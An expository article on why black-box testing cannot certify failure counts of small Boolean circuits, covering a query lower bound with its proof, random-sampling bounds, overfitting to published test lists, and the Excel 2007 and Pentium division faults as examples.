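# Limits of black-box testing for global properties of small Boolean circuits

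## Circuits, queries and claims about every input

In black-box testing, the tester picks inputs, runs the system on them, and compares the outputs with the correct ones, without looking inside the system. The difficulty is that the tester usually wants to draw a conclusion about all inputs after trying only some of them. Boolean circuits are a good place to study this difficulty because they are finite and can be counted, and because the tester knows a limit on the circuit's size before running any tests. At first sight, knowing that limit seems very useful.

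### Circuits and truth tables

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns n input bits into one output bit. An AND gate outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 when at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The wires contain no loops, so a circuit computes its answer in one pass. Its size s is its number of gates, as in *Defining computation*, a chapter of Boaz Barak's online textbook. (Conventions vary a little. The University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits*, a set of course notes, leaves NOT gates out of the size and lets the other gates take any number of inputs.)

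Barak's chapter uses the majority function on three bits as an early example. The function outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, which happens exactly when some pair of inputs are both 1. Three AND gates check the three pairs and two OR gates combine the results, which makes five gates. Here is the value of every gate on all eight inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | a = x₁ AND x₂ | b = x₂ AND x₃ | c = x₁ AND x₃ | d = a OR b | output = d OR c |
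|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs and the last column together form the function's truth table, which has 2^n rows for n input bits. Different circuits can have the same truth table. For example, (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND (x₁ OR x₂)) also computes majority, but with four gates instead of five.

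In a black-box query, the tester chooses an input and sees its output bit, which together make one row of the truth table. White-box access also gives the tester the circuit diagram (or, for a neural network, the weights), so they can compute the intermediate values for any input.

Suppose a builder forgets the gate c and takes d as the output. Columns d and "output" agree on seven rows and differ on the input 101. A tester who tries only the other seven inputs will see the correct majority value every time.

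Let f output 1 on each input where the system gives a wrong answer and 0 everywhere else. If one circuit of size s computes the system's answers and another of size s′ computes the correct ones, a circuit for f can combine the two and compare their outputs, which takes four more gates. So when the system and its specification are both small circuits, f has a small circuit too. The failure count C(f) is the number of inputs on which f outputs 1. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask a tester to estimate this count. For the majority circuit with the missing gate, C(f) = 1.

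### How few small circuits there are

Every Boolean function has a circuit. The University of Waterloo notes construct one by using an AND gate for each row of the truth table where the function is 1 and joining them all with an OR gate. This stores the table in the circuit, and for n inputs it can take up to 2^n AND gates. That is at most 8 for n = 3, but for n = 64 the table has about 1.8 × 10^19 rows, too many for a circuit with ten thousand gates to store. Such a circuit can compute only a function whose table has a short description, and very few tables have one.

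A simple count shows how few. To be generous, let a gate be any function of two bits. There are 16 of these, since such a function has a four-row table with a 0 or a 1 in each row. AND and OR are among them, and so is NOT, as a gate that ignores one of its inputs. Williams (2011), in *An Overview of Circuit Complexity*, shows that the choice of gate set changes the size of the smallest circuit by at most a constant factor, as long as the set can express every function and each gate takes a bounded number of inputs. To specify a gate one picks its type (16 options) and the source of each of its two inputs (at most s + n options each, since a source is either another gate or an input bit). That gives at most 16(s + n)² options per gate, and therefore at most

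(16(s + n)²)^s

circuits with s gates, if the last gate is the output. Smaller circuits fall under the same bound, because one can pad them with gates that merely copy a value. Kulikov (2010), in *Circuit and Multiplicative Complexity*, has nearly the same formula, with s + n + 2 in place of s + n because his circuits may also use the constants 0 and 1.

The number of all Boolean functions on n bits is 2^(2^n), one for each way of filling in the 2^n rows. With n = 64 and s = 10,000, the two numbers are:

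- circuits of size at most 10,000: no more than about 2^306,000
- all functions on 64 bits: 2^18,446,744,073,709,551,616

About 38 kilobytes are enough to specify any one of the small circuits, whereas storing an arbitrary truth table on 64 input bits takes more than two billion gigabytes.

The first figure is an overestimate. *Boolean Circuit Complexity of Regular Languages* (2014) allows only AND, OR and NOT gates and divides by the number of ways to number the same gates, which lowers the exponent to roughly 163,000. The growth rate stays the same. *Code as data, data as code*, another chapter of Barak's textbook, derives that rate from program length. A circuit of size s can be written as a program of O(s log s) bits, so circuits of that size compute at most 2^(O(s log s)) functions. Counting also shows how much the size limit excludes. Rao (2023), in *Counting arguments, Turing machines*,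 states that for large enough n some function has no circuit with fewer than 2^n/(3n) gates. At n = 64 that is nearly 10^17 gates, a figure the formula above confirms.

Black-box testing might need far fewer queries than there are inputs. Each query returns one bit, and a well-chosen query might rule out half of the remaining candidates. If every query did so, 306,000 queries would reduce 2^306,000 candidates to a single function. The tester would then know the whole truth table, and therefore all of its properties, after on the order of s log s queries. At a million queries per second, this would take about a third of a second, whereas testing all 2^64 inputs would take about 585,000 years. The tester may not even need to identify the function, since it only has to learn whether the function has failures.

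The count gives only a lower bound: at least 306,000 yes-or-no answers are needed to tell 2^306,000 different functions apart. It does not show that 306,000 answers are enough, because it does not show that any query splits the candidates evenly. For example, for each 64-bit input there is a circuit that outputs 1 on that input alone. Each such circuit needs at most 127 gates, with up to 64 NOT gates and 63 AND gates to check that all 64 bits match. A query that returns 0 eliminates only one of these 2^64 circuits. Wu and colleagues prove that this obstacle applies to counting failures, even when the tester knows that the circuit is small.

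### Three kinds of claim

How much the obstacle matters depends on what the tester wants to claim.

If a tester claims only that the system handles one particular input correctly, one query is enough to check the claim, because it doesn't depend on the rest of the truth table.

A more ambitious claim, here called a fraction claim, is that at most a fraction ε of all inputs fail. It covers the whole table but allows some failures, and the number allowed grows with the size of the table.

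Finally, a tester may claim that no input fails, or that at most M inputs fail, where M is a fixed number. We call this a count claim. It also concerns the whole table, but the number of failures it allows does not grow as input bits are added.

Fraction claims and count claims are both global properties, because their truth depends on the whole truth table. On small tables they can be equivalent. With n = 20 there are 1,048,576 inputs, so "at most one input in a million fails" means the same as "at most one input fails". With n = 64, the first claim allows about 18 trillion failing inputs, while the second still allows only one. A tester can check the fraction claim, with a small margin, by sampling random inputs, and the number of samples needed does not depend on n. No such method exists for the count claim unless the tester knows more about the system.

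The majority circuit with the missing gate is correct on the input 110 and fails only on 101, one of its eight inputs. It therefore satisfies the claim "at most a quarter of inputs fail" but not "no input fails". Only a query at 101 reveals the failure.

The choice between the two global claims depends partly on how much harm failures do. A fraction claim is appropriate if inputs arrive at random and each failure does a little damage. It gives little assurance if a single failure would be a disaster, or if somebody is deliberately looking for the failing input.

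### What a tester may do

A limit on testing is only interesting if it holds for clever testers, so a tester should be defined broadly. Wu and colleagues define an evaluation protocol as a rule for choosing queries and a procedure that turns the queries and their answers into an estimate. The rule may be adaptive, randomized, or both.

An adaptive tester chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, which can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the tester knows that the circuit reads its 64 input bits as a number and outputs 1 exactly when that number is at least some unknown threshold. An adaptive tester can find the threshold in 64 queries by repeatedly querying the middle of the remaining range and discarding the half that cannot contain the threshold. The halving argument works exactly here, because there are 2^64 candidates and each query removes half of those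 that remain. A tester who must choose every query in advance needs essentially the whole table, because two neighbouring thresholds give functions that differ on a single input.

A randomized tester chooses some queries by chance. If a circuit is wrong on half of its inputs but right on every input in a fixed list of tests, a tester who uses only that list will always pass it, while one who draws inputs uniformly at random catches an error with probability one half on each draw.

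A randomized tester certifies a property if, for every circuit in the class considered, it reaches the correct verdict with at least a stated probability, such as two thirds. The probability comes from the tester's own random choices. The circuit is fixed beforehand and may be the worst one in the class for that tester, so a method that works for most circuits but fails for a few does not certify the property for the class. For a yes-or-no verdict, the choice of two thirds matters little, because repeating the whole test and taking the majority verdict can bring the probability as close to 1 as desired.

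None of this limits the tester's computing time. The number of queries measures how much information the tester collects, while computing time measures the work of choosing the queries and drawing conclusions from the answers. A tester with 306,000 answers could in principle check all 2^306,000 candidate circuits and keep those that match. This requires a modest number of queries, but no physical computer could finish the computation. A proof that a task needs many queries therefore holds even against a tester with unlimited computing power. Wu and colleagues study only limits on information, and they assume that the evaluator knows exactly which tasks the claim covers.

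With white-box access, counting queries no longer makes sense, because a tester can work out every row of the truth table from the diagram without querying the system. The only limit is computing time. Williams notes that a circuit's size roughly measures the time one processor needs to evaluate it. At 10,000 steps per input, filling in the table for n = 64 takes about 1.8 × 10^23 steps. There might be a shortcut that gets the answer from the diagram without going through the table, but a lower bound on queries has no bearing on whether one exists.

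### Why the question arises for neural networks

Wu and colleagues took up circuits because people who evaluate neural networks face the same gap between tests and claims. An evaluator typically has a finite set of prompts and a score, and would like to conclude that a language model can do arithmetic or that it behaves safely. An accuracy score supports a fraction claim about prompts like those in the test, but "The model adds any two numbers correctly" is a count claim with M = 0. In their framework the evaluator can query the model but cannot retrain it, modify it or look inside it, which amounts to black-box access. Circuits are a reasonable stand-in, since *Defining computation* describes a neural network as a circuit with a different set of gates. One example is the threshold gate, which outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value. A single threshold gate with all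 weights equal to 1 and a threshold of 2 computes the three-bit majority function that took five gates above. But a theorem about all circuits of a given size need not apply to the networks that training produces. Wu and colleagues expect similar impossibility results for neural networks and transformers (the type of network behind most language models), but they do not prove any.

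## Counting the failures of a small circuit

Wu and colleagues presented their result on failure counts at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. The tester knows that a circuit has n input bits and at most s gates, and wants to estimate its failure count C(f). An estimate is good if it lies within M of the true count. Theorem 3.10 of the paper limits what such a tester can achieve. For some constant c, all large enough n and every s ≥ cn, if

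T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2),

then no tester who makes at most T queries, even an adaptive and randomized one, can give a good estimate with probability at least 2/3 for every circuit of size at most s.

The right-hand side is a quarter of the number of rows in the truth table. The tester therefore needs more than 2^n / (4(2M + 1)) queries, and each extra input bit doubles that number. The size s does not appear in the inequality because allowing more gates only adds functions to the class, and a tester who fails on some function in a small class still fails on it when the class grows.

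### No failures, or a short run of them

In the proof, we toss a fair coin to choose between two kinds of function that are hard for the tester to tell apart. We treat each input as a number from 0 to 2^n − 1. On heads, the function is f₀, which outputs 0 everywhere and so has no failures. On tails, we pick a starting point a uniformly at random, and the function fails on exactly W = 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, from a to a + W − 1.

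The length W is just large enough that no single estimate is within M of the true count in both cases. An estimate of M or less is off by at least M + 1 if the true count is 2M + 1, and an estimate above M is off by more than M if the true count is 0. If the interval had only 2M inputs, the tester could always answer M and be off by at most M.

A deterministic tester makes no random choices. It may still be adaptive, but its first query is always the same, and as long as every answer is 0, so is each later query. Raskhodnikova (2025) uses this observation in a very similar proof in *Sublinear Algorithms*, a lecture course at Boston University. The tester therefore has one fixed list of at most T inputs that it tries if it finds no failure. If the interval contains none of these inputs, the tester gets the same answers as it would from f₀ and gives the same estimate.

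Wu and colleagues bound the probability that any of the T queries hits the interval by TW/2^n, which is slightly too low for the intervals they use. With 16 inputs and W = 3, an interval that has to fit between 0 and 15 can start in only 14 places. Input 5 lies in three of these 14 intervals, so a query there hits with probability 3/14, not 3/16. Letting intervals wrap around, so that 0 follows 15, makes the bound valid. There are then 16 intervals, and every input lies in exactly three of them. In general, each query lies in W of the 2^n intervals, so T queries hit with probability at most TW/2^n. The theorem's condition makes this at most 1/4, so all the queries miss the interval with probability at least 3/4.

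The tester must fix an estimate to give when all answers are 0. If the estimate is M or less, the tester is wrong whenever the coin produced an interval and the queries missed it, which has probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the estimate is more than M, the tester is wrong whenever the coin produced f₀, which has probability 1/2. Either way, the probability of failure is at least 3/8, which exceeds the permitted 1/3.

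Wu and colleagues also get 3/8, by multiplying a probability of 3/4 for all-zero answers by a probability of 1/2 for an error given such answers. Neither factor is quite right, because all-zero answers are mild evidence for f₀. If the queries miss the interval with probability exactly 3/4, all-zero answers have probability 7/8, and an interval is present in 3/7 of those cases. The product is still 3/8. The theorem also holds if intervals must fit inside the range instead of wrapping around. The queries then miss the interval with probability above 2/3, so the tester still fails with probability above 1/3.

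The same argument applies to a tester that only decides whether at most M inputs fail. It must accept f₀ and reject any circuit with M + 1 failures, so an interval of M + 1 inputs is long enough. The condition relaxes to T(M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2), which rules out testers that make nearly twice as many queries.

### Yao's principle

So far the tester has made no random choices. To extend the result to randomized testers, we can treat such a tester as tossing all its coins before the first query and then following the deterministic plan that the coins select. Every deterministic plan fails with probability at least 3/8 on a function drawn as above, so a random mixture of plans does too. This 3/8 is an average over functions, and at least one function must be as bad as the average. So for every randomized tester there is a circuit on which it fails with probability at least 3/8.

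This step is named after Andrew Yao, who proposed the principle in 1977. Raskhodnikova describes it as a table with a row for each function and a column for each deterministic tester, where each entry records whether that tester is right about that function. If every column has a large share of wrong entries, then so does any mixture of columns, and some row must have at least that share of wrong entries.

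Lower bounds need only this half of the principle. *Minimax Principle*, a set of course notes from the University of Waterloo, describes it as the easy, perhaps even trivial, direction. The full principle adds that some random choice of function always gives a limit matching what the best randomized tester can achieve. The notes also apply the easy direction to graphs. The tester checks whether particular pairs of vertices are joined, and must distinguish a complete bipartite graph (two groups of vertices, with every possible edge between the groups and none inside them) from the same graph with one extra edge at a random place inside a group. The extra edge corresponds to the failing interval.

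Raskhodnikova gives an even closer example, in which a tester receives a long string of bits that is either all 0 or contains a block of 1s covering a fraction ε of its positions. She shows that telling the two cases apart takes at least 1/(3ε) queries. If the string is a truth table and ε = W/2^n, this gives a bound of about 2^n/(3W), slightly stronger than the one in the theorem. For a claim about the fraction of failures, ε and the bound stay the same as n grows, but for a claim about the number of failures, each added input bit halves ε and doubles the bound.

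Her argument places no limit on how complicated the string may be. The remaining step of the proof shows that small circuits can still compute such truth tables, so a tester cannot rule them out just by knowing that the system is a small circuit.

### Building the interval from gates

A circuit for the interval has to check that x ≥ a and x ≤ b, where a and b are the first and last failing inputs. Both are constants, so the builder can hard-wire them.

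A circuit can check whether x ≥ a by processing the bits from lowest to highest and keeping one running value, which is 1 when the part of x processed so far is at least the matching part of a. The value starts at 1 because two empty parts are equal. If the next bit of a is 0, a 1 in x makes x's part larger and a 0 leaves the comparison unchanged, so the new value is (bit of x) OR (old value). If the next bit of a is 1, a 0 in x makes x's part smaller and a 1 leaves the comparison unchanged, so the new value is (bit of x) AND (old value). Each bit takes one gate except the lowest, which needs none because the new value is either the bit of x or the constant 1.

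A circuit for x ≥ b + 1 followed by a NOT gate checks x ≤ b. One more gate combines the two results. It is an AND gate for an ordinary interval and an OR gate for one that wraps around. The total is at most 2n gates.

With four input bits x₃x₂x₁x₀, highest first, the interval {5, 6, 7} gives

(x₃ OR (x₂ AND (x₁ OR x₀))) AND (NOT x₃).

The left bracket is 1 for inputs of at least 5, and the right one for inputs of at most 7. Five gates suffice.

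Wu and colleagues state that the circuit has size O(n) but do not specify the constant c. With the construction above, c = 2 is enough, since f₀ takes two gates (x₀ AND NOT x₀). They chose intervals because an arbitrary set of failing inputs need not have a small circuit. For n = 128, checking for 2,001 scattered inputs one at a time takes about 250,000 gates, whereas checking for an interval of 2,001 inputs takes at most 256.

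The failures can also fill a block instead of an interval. The 2^128 inputs can be divided into 2^117 blocks of 2^11 = 2,048 inputs that share their first 117 bits, and the circuit fails on one block chosen at random. To do this, it compares the first 117 bits of its input with a fixed pattern, which takes at most 233 gates. Each query rules out only one block, so for M = 1,000 the limit on the tester is almost the same as with intervals, and blocks never wrap around.

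### A circuit with 128 input bits

For n = 128 and M = 1,000, the theorem's condition is T × 2,001 ≤ 2^126. A tester who makes 4 × 10^34 queries therefore cannot reliably estimate the failure count to within 1,000, even when told that the circuit has at most 256 gates. At a million queries per second, that many queries would take more than 10^21 years. Other error margins give the following figures:

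| Allowed error M | Failing inputs in the interval | Queries that are not enough | Share of inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.5 × 10^37 | 2.9 × 10^−39 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 4.2 × 10^34 | 5.9 × 10^−36 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,001 | 4.2 × 10^31 | 5.9 × 10^−33 |
| 10^18 | about 2 × 10^18 | 4.2 × 10^19 | 5.9 × 10^−21 |

Even a tester whose count may be off by 10^18 failures needs more than 10^19 queries. These lower bounds are nearly tight for the easier task of telling a circuit with no failures from one with at least 2M + 1, because about 1.1 × 2^n/(2M + 1) uniformly random queries will hit at least one failure in the second circuit with probability 2/3.

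### One failing input

When M = 0, the tester has to get the count exactly right, and the interval shrinks to a single input. The failing function is then a point function, which outputs 1 on exactly one input. The condition becomes T ≤ 2^(n−2), so a tester who has tried a quarter of all inputs and seen no failure still cannot say with the required reliability whether one exists. For n = 64, a quarter of all inputs is 4.6 × 10^18 queries.

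*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) applies the same idea to programs. It describes a program that returns 0 promptly on every input except one value m, on which it runs forever. The domain is infinite, so m can lie outside any finite set of inputs a tester has fixed, and no such set is enough. A circuit has only 2^n inputs, so a tester could settle the matter by trying them all. The circuit theorem concerns how much of that search a tester can skip.

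Limiting the circuit to a short description doesn't let the tester succeed, because an answer of 0 rules out very few candidates. By the counting formula, about 5,400 bits are enough to specify any circuit with 256 gates on 128 input bits. But by the theorem, a tester that makes some 10^31 times that many queries still fails when M = 1,000. Even if the tester knows that a random interval of 2,001 failures is present, the average query gives about 7 × 10^−34 bits of information about its location.

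*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) compares several kinds of question that a learner might ask about an unknown set. One kind, the membership query, is the same as a black-box query. Angluin showed that a learner who knows the set contains exactly one n-bit string may still need 2^n − 1 membership queries to find that string. In her proof, an opponent answers "no" while at least two strings remain possible.

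The result changes if the learner can propose a complete set and either hear that it is correct or receive a counterexample. Suppose the learner always proposes the majority vote of the remaining candidates, meaning the set of elements that belong to more than half of them. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of the candidates, so the learner needs only about log₂ N such questions for N candidates (Angluin). For circuits with 256 gates on 128 bits, this is at most about 5,400 questions, which is again the description length. For a point function, one question is enough, because the learner can propose "no input fails" and receive the failing input in reply. But answering such questions requires the ability to find a failure anywhere in the table, which is the search the black-box tester wanted to avoid.

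### The objection that an adversary places the failures

The theorem concerns the worst circuit in the class. One can object that the builders of real systems do not study the test plan in order to hide a fault where the tester will not look. On this view, the theorem shows that a malicious builder can deceive a tester, which is unsurprising, but does not show how ordinary systems behave.

The objection is right about the form of the guarantee, since "for every circuit" includes circuits that nobody will ever build. It is less convincing about the proof, where the position of the interval is random and independent of the test plan. The same random draw defeats every tester with T queries, including one who changes plans at the last moment. The only contrived assumption is that an interval of failures might exist.

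That assumption is hard to dismiss on grounds of complexity. The failing function needs at most 2n gates, so only a very tight size limit excludes it. A circuit of s gates with at most two inputs each reads at most s + 1 input bits. With 20 gates and 128 input bits, it ignores at least 107 of them, and if it fails anywhere, it fails on at least one input in 2^21, or about two million. Random queries would soon find such a failure. A limit of 2n gates or more allows every point function and every interval.

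A preference for small circuits has the same weakness. A tester who sees only zeros and picks the smallest circuit that fits will pick f₀. That choice is wrong for every interval that the queries missed.

Faults of this kind also occur by accident. In 2007 users found that Microsoft Excel 2007 displayed 77.1 × 850 as 100,000 instead of 65,535. According to *Excel 2007 Bug* (Plus, 2007), the fault affected six numbers just below 65,535 and six just below 65,536. Each group spans about 0.00000000005, which has room for only about six 64-bit floating-point values, so the failing inputs formed two short runs of neighbours. Excel stored the right result but displayed it wrongly, according to Microsoft's *Fix for issue in Excel 2007 involving calculation of numbers around 65,535*. If the display routine is treated as a function of the 64-bit pattern it receives, it fails on 12 of about 1.8 × 10^19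 patterns.

Knowing roughly where the fault lay was not always enough to reproduce it. *Microsoft Acknowledges Floating Point Bug in Excel 2007* (BetaNews, 2007) tested whole numbers whose product is 65,535, and Excel displayed the right answer. Excel also handled 88.3 × 742.18573 correctly. That product is about 0.00004 below 65,535, which is still far outside the faulty range.

This famous fault shows that ordinary programming can produce a short failing interval without anyone designing it to evade a tester, though a single case cannot show how common such faults are. It also shows that the inputs people use can be far from uniformly distributed. Everyday products such as 77.1 × 850 fell in the faulty range because the exact answer was 65,535 and the computer's rounding put the stored value slightly below it. A tester drawing 64-bit patterns at random would almost never have picked a value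 in that range.

### What a prior could change

A tester who rejects the worst-case view can start from a prior, which assigns each possible circuit a probability before any testing. The guarantee then applies to circuits drawn from that prior rather than to every circuit in the class. It is only as reliable as the prior, so the tester needs a reason to believe the prior.

Suppose the tester gives probability p to a randomly placed interval of W failures and 1 − p to f₀. If all answers are 0, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of an interval by the probability that the queries would have missed it. Under the theorem's condition, this factor lies between 3/4 and 1. If p is 50%, the tester's final probability of an interval is at least about 43%, and if p is 1%, it is at least about 0.75%. With n = 128, M = 1,000 and a million queries, the factor differs from 1 by about 6 × 10^−30. A tester who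 ends up confident that there is no such interval must therefore have been almost as confident before making any queries.

Priors that favour simple functions can still give very different starting probabilities. One such prior gives each function a weight that halves with every extra bit in its shortest description. Describing an interval of known length takes n bits for its starting point plus k bits for the rest, so each interval gets a weight of about 2^−(n+k). There are 2^n such intervals, so their combined weight is about 2^−k. If k is 20, that is about one in a million, however large n is, and no feasible number of tests will noticeably reduce it. Another prior might count the description length of every gate separately, at about 21 bits per gate for circuits of this size. The 2^128 interval circuits built above would then have a combined weight of about 2^−5,300, and the tester would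 nearly rule them out before making a query.

Both priors favour simple circuits, but they disagree enormously about the case that matters. A tester who sees only zeros cannot use them to choose between the priors, because f₀ and nearly all the interval circuits give the same answers. The tester would need other evidence, such as a record of how often similar systems turned out to have rare faults and what those faults looked like. The Excel fault would belong in that record.

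A prior can also make tests more useful by linking the tested inputs to the untested ones. If faults in a certain kind of program cluster near the points where its code switches from one rule to another, the tester can concentrate queries there. If the tester has good reason to think any fault affects at least one input in 100,000, a million random queries without a failure reduce the odds of a fault by a factor of about 22,000. Wu and colleagues recommend that any guarantee state its assumptions, and they leave open which kinds of structure would make exact claims testable. Their one positive example is the class of parity functions, where an incorrect function is wrong on exactly half of all inputs.

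## Random tests and the Pentium division fault

A tester who cannot count a circuit's failures can still bound the fraction of inputs that fail by drawing inputs independently and uniformly at random and checking every answer.

### What a clean run supports

Suppose a fraction ε of all inputs fail. One random test then passes with probability 1 − ε, and m independent tests all pass with probability (1 − ε)^m. Because 1 − ε is never more than e^(−ε), this probability is at most

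e^(−εm).

If a fraction ε of inputs fail, the tester needs ln 20 / ε random tests, or about 3/ε, to keep the chance of a clean run to at most 5%. For ε = 0.001 that is 2,996 tests. In this sense, a clean run of that length supports the claim "failure rate below 0.001" at 95% confidence.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of input bits or the size of the circuit, so 2,996 tests would be enough even if the circuit had a billion gates or its truth table had no pattern. But the claim is weak, because on 64-bit inputs a failure rate of one in a thousand means about 1.8 × 10^16 failures. To exclude even a single failure this way, the tester has to reduce ε to 2^−64, which makes 3/ε three times the number of rows in the truth table. Trying every input once then takes fewer tests.

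The 95% describes the method, not the particular circuit. The probability that this circuit's failure rate is below 0.001 also depends on the tester's prior. If the tester starts out thinking it equally likely that the circuit has no failures or that it fails on exactly one input in a thousand, a clean run lowers the probability of the second to just under 5%. If the alternative is instead that it fails on one input in a million, that probability falls only to 49.9%.

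A run with one failure can still support the same claim at the same confidence, if the tester decides in advance to tolerate one failure and runs about 4,700 tests. The tolerance has to be set in advance because a tester who raises it after each failure will eventually accept anything.

The derivation holds for any sampling distribution, not just the uniform one, so the tester can draw inputs from, say, a log of real requests. The claim then applies only to failures under that distribution, which may differ from the distribution of inputs the system receives later.

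### Fresh tests and a fixed list

The argument requires the circuit to be fixed before anyone draws the tests. Suppose instead that a standards body draws m random inputs once, publishes the list, and uses it to judge every circuit of at most s gates submitted from then on. The list now has to work for all of those circuits at once.

A particular circuit with a failure rate of ε or more passes the list with probability at most e^(−εm). If the class H contains |H| functions, the probability that at least one bad function passes is at most the sum of these probabilities, |H| e^(−εm). To keep this below δ, it is enough to have

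m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For n = 64 and s = 10,000, the counting formula gave at most about 2^306,000 functions, so ln|H| is about 212,000. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the list needs about 212 million tests, some 70,000 times as many as one circuit needs with fresh tests. The confidence level accounts for only 3,000 of them, and nearly all the rest are needed because the circuit may be chosen after the list is known.

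Learning theorists use the same bound for a different purpose. In *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, Rivest and Sloan (1988) describe a learner who tries K candidate rules one by one on a random set of labelled examples and keeps the first that fits them all. With |H| replaced by K, the formula gives the number of examples after which this rule is probably right on most new cases. They credit the method to earlier work by Valiant and by Blumer and colleagues. Since there are few short rules, a short rule that fits many examples is unlikely to fit by luck. *Occam's Razor*, a textbook chapter, treats results of this kind as a formal justification, in a restricted setting, for preferring short explanations.

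The guarantee still concerns the fraction of inputs answered correctly. Rivest and Sloan say it would be unreasonable to demand correct answers on bizarre inputs that almost never occur. They also study a stricter learner, which must never give a wrong answer but may say "I don't know". It keeps every candidate that fits the examples and answers only where all of them agree. This learner would be useless for the class of all small circuits. If a circuit fits the examples and is about 130 gates below the size limit, those extra gates are enough to flip its answer at any one untested 64-bit input. The candidates therefore disagree on every untested input, and the learner never answers there. Rivest and Sloan avoid the problem with a teacher who gives examples for one gate at a time, which keeps each list of candidates short.

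The size limit is itself an assumption, and a tester could check it only approximately. The method in *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) takes roughly s²/ε queries and can accept a function that is only close to one computed by a small circuit.

In many practical cases, a test list must work for more than one circuit but not for all circuits. Suppose the list is secret, and a builder may submit up to 1,000 circuits, hears only "pass" or "fail" each time, and stops at the first pass. Until a circuit passes, every verdict is "fail", so the builder's plan determines the sequence of submissions in advance. The list therefore has to work for only those 1,000 circuits, and about 9,900 tests are enough for ε = 0.001. If the builder also learns which inputs failed, they gradually learn the list itself, and that many tests is no longer enough.

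### Memorizing a public list

A builder who has the list of tests can store it in the circuit, just as a large enough circuit can store a whole truth table. Storing m tests on n-bit inputs takes at most mn + n − 1 gates if the tests share n NOT gates, or about 192,000 gates for 2,996 tests on 64-bit inputs. The circuit outputs 0 on every unlisted input, so it passes every test but is wrong on every unlisted input whose correct answer is 1.

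With a limit of 10,000 gates, the circuit can store only 155 inputs in this way. A subtler cheat can pass many more tests because it is wrong only in one small region and stores only the tests that fall there. The first nine bits of the 64-bit inputs divide them into 512 blocks. However the tester chooses 92,000 public tests, some block contains at most 179 of them. Let f be a circuit that outputs 1 everywhere in that block except at those tests, and 0 outside it. Checking the nine bits and the 179 exceptions takes fewer than 10,000 gates. Adding f to a correct circuit, along with four gates that flip the answer wherever f is 1, produces a system that fails on exactly those inputs.

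This system passes all 92,000 tests but fails on nearly one input in 512, about twice the rate the tester wanted to exclude. If the correct circuit is small, the whole system has close to 10,000 gates. A fixed list of tests for circuits of that size therefore needs more than 92,000 tests, and 212 million are enough. The number required is probably well inside this range, because the counting formula overcounts the circuits and the cheat uses 55 gates for every test it stores.

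A builder can make a circuit memorize a published list of tests without intending to. If the builder keeps adjusting the circuit until it passes, it can end up performing better on those tests than on the task as a whole. The bound of 3/ε holds again if new tests are drawn at random after the builder has finished.

### One division in nine billion

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, shows how these numbers work out for a real circuit. It divided some pairs of numbers wrongly. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* (2011) that he found the fault while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2) on several computers. As a check, he computed each sum twice, once with the processor's floating-point unit and once with slower integer arithmetic that carried more digits.

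In June 1994 Thomas Nicely's count of primes disagreed with a published value. He spent the summer rewriting his program and found a fault in his compiler. On 4 October he saw that the sum of reciprocals he had computed on a Pentium differed from the sum from an older Intel 486 by far more than rounding could explain. He used a binary search to trace the error to a single operation, 1/824,633,702,441. He then ruled out the compiler and the hardware around the chip, partly by trying a Pentium on display in an office supply store. On 30 October he wrote to people who had access to other Pentiums, and within about three weeks the story was on CNN.

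Intel had already found the fault in its own testing earlier that year and was preparing a corrected chip. It first offered replacements only to customers who could show a need, then in December offered them to everyone. In January 1995 it announced a $475 million charge against earnings.

According to Nicely, Intel put the failure rate at one in 8.77 billion random divisions. A tester would have needed about 26 billion random divisions for a 95% chance of at least one failure, by the 3/ε rule. A million random divisions would have had about a one in 9,000 chance of catching the fault.

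One Pentium could do all twenty-six billion divisions in under four hours, given a trusted source of correct quotients to compare with. This estimate uses *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug* (Pratt 2005, first published in 1995), which equates nine billion divisions with 75 minutes of the chip's division time. The fault was much easier to find than the ones in the theorem of Wu and colleagues. It affected only a small fraction of operand pairs, but by Pratt's figures that is about 2.3 × 10^21 double-precision pairs, even ignoring signs and exponents, which have no effect on the fault. A fault a billion times rarer would still give wrong quotients for some two trillion pairs, and the four-hour run would almost certainly miss it.

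### Which divisors were at risk

To see why the failures were so rare, it helps to follow a division. The account here comes from Edelman (1997), in *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug*. The processor scales the dividend and the divisor d to lie between 1 and 2, and the dividend becomes the first remainder p. At each step the processor picks a digit q from −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and replaces p with

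4(p − qd).

The digits, read in base 4, make up the quotient. Because digits can be negative, later ones can correct a choice of q that is slightly too high or too low. This works only while p stays between −8d/3 and 8d/3. Beyond that range, even an endless run of 2s cannot correct the error.

The divider looks up each quotient digit in a table of 2,048 cells, using seven leading bits of the remainder p and four bits of the divisor d to select the cell. Five cells held 0 instead of 2. Suppose d is just under 1.125 and p is 2.9, which can select one of these cells. With the correct digit 2, the next remainder is about 4(2.9 − 2.25) = 2.6, within the limit of 3. With the digit 0, it is 11.6, and later digits cannot correct the error.

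Edelman shows that divisions very rarely reach the five bad cells out of 2,048. If every cell were equally likely at each of a division's 34 steps, about 8% of divisions would hit one. But the processor can reach a bad cell only from the cell directly below, and only if it arrived there from the very top of the region for −2 or −1. Each of these moves requires nearly every relevant bit in the remainder to be 1.

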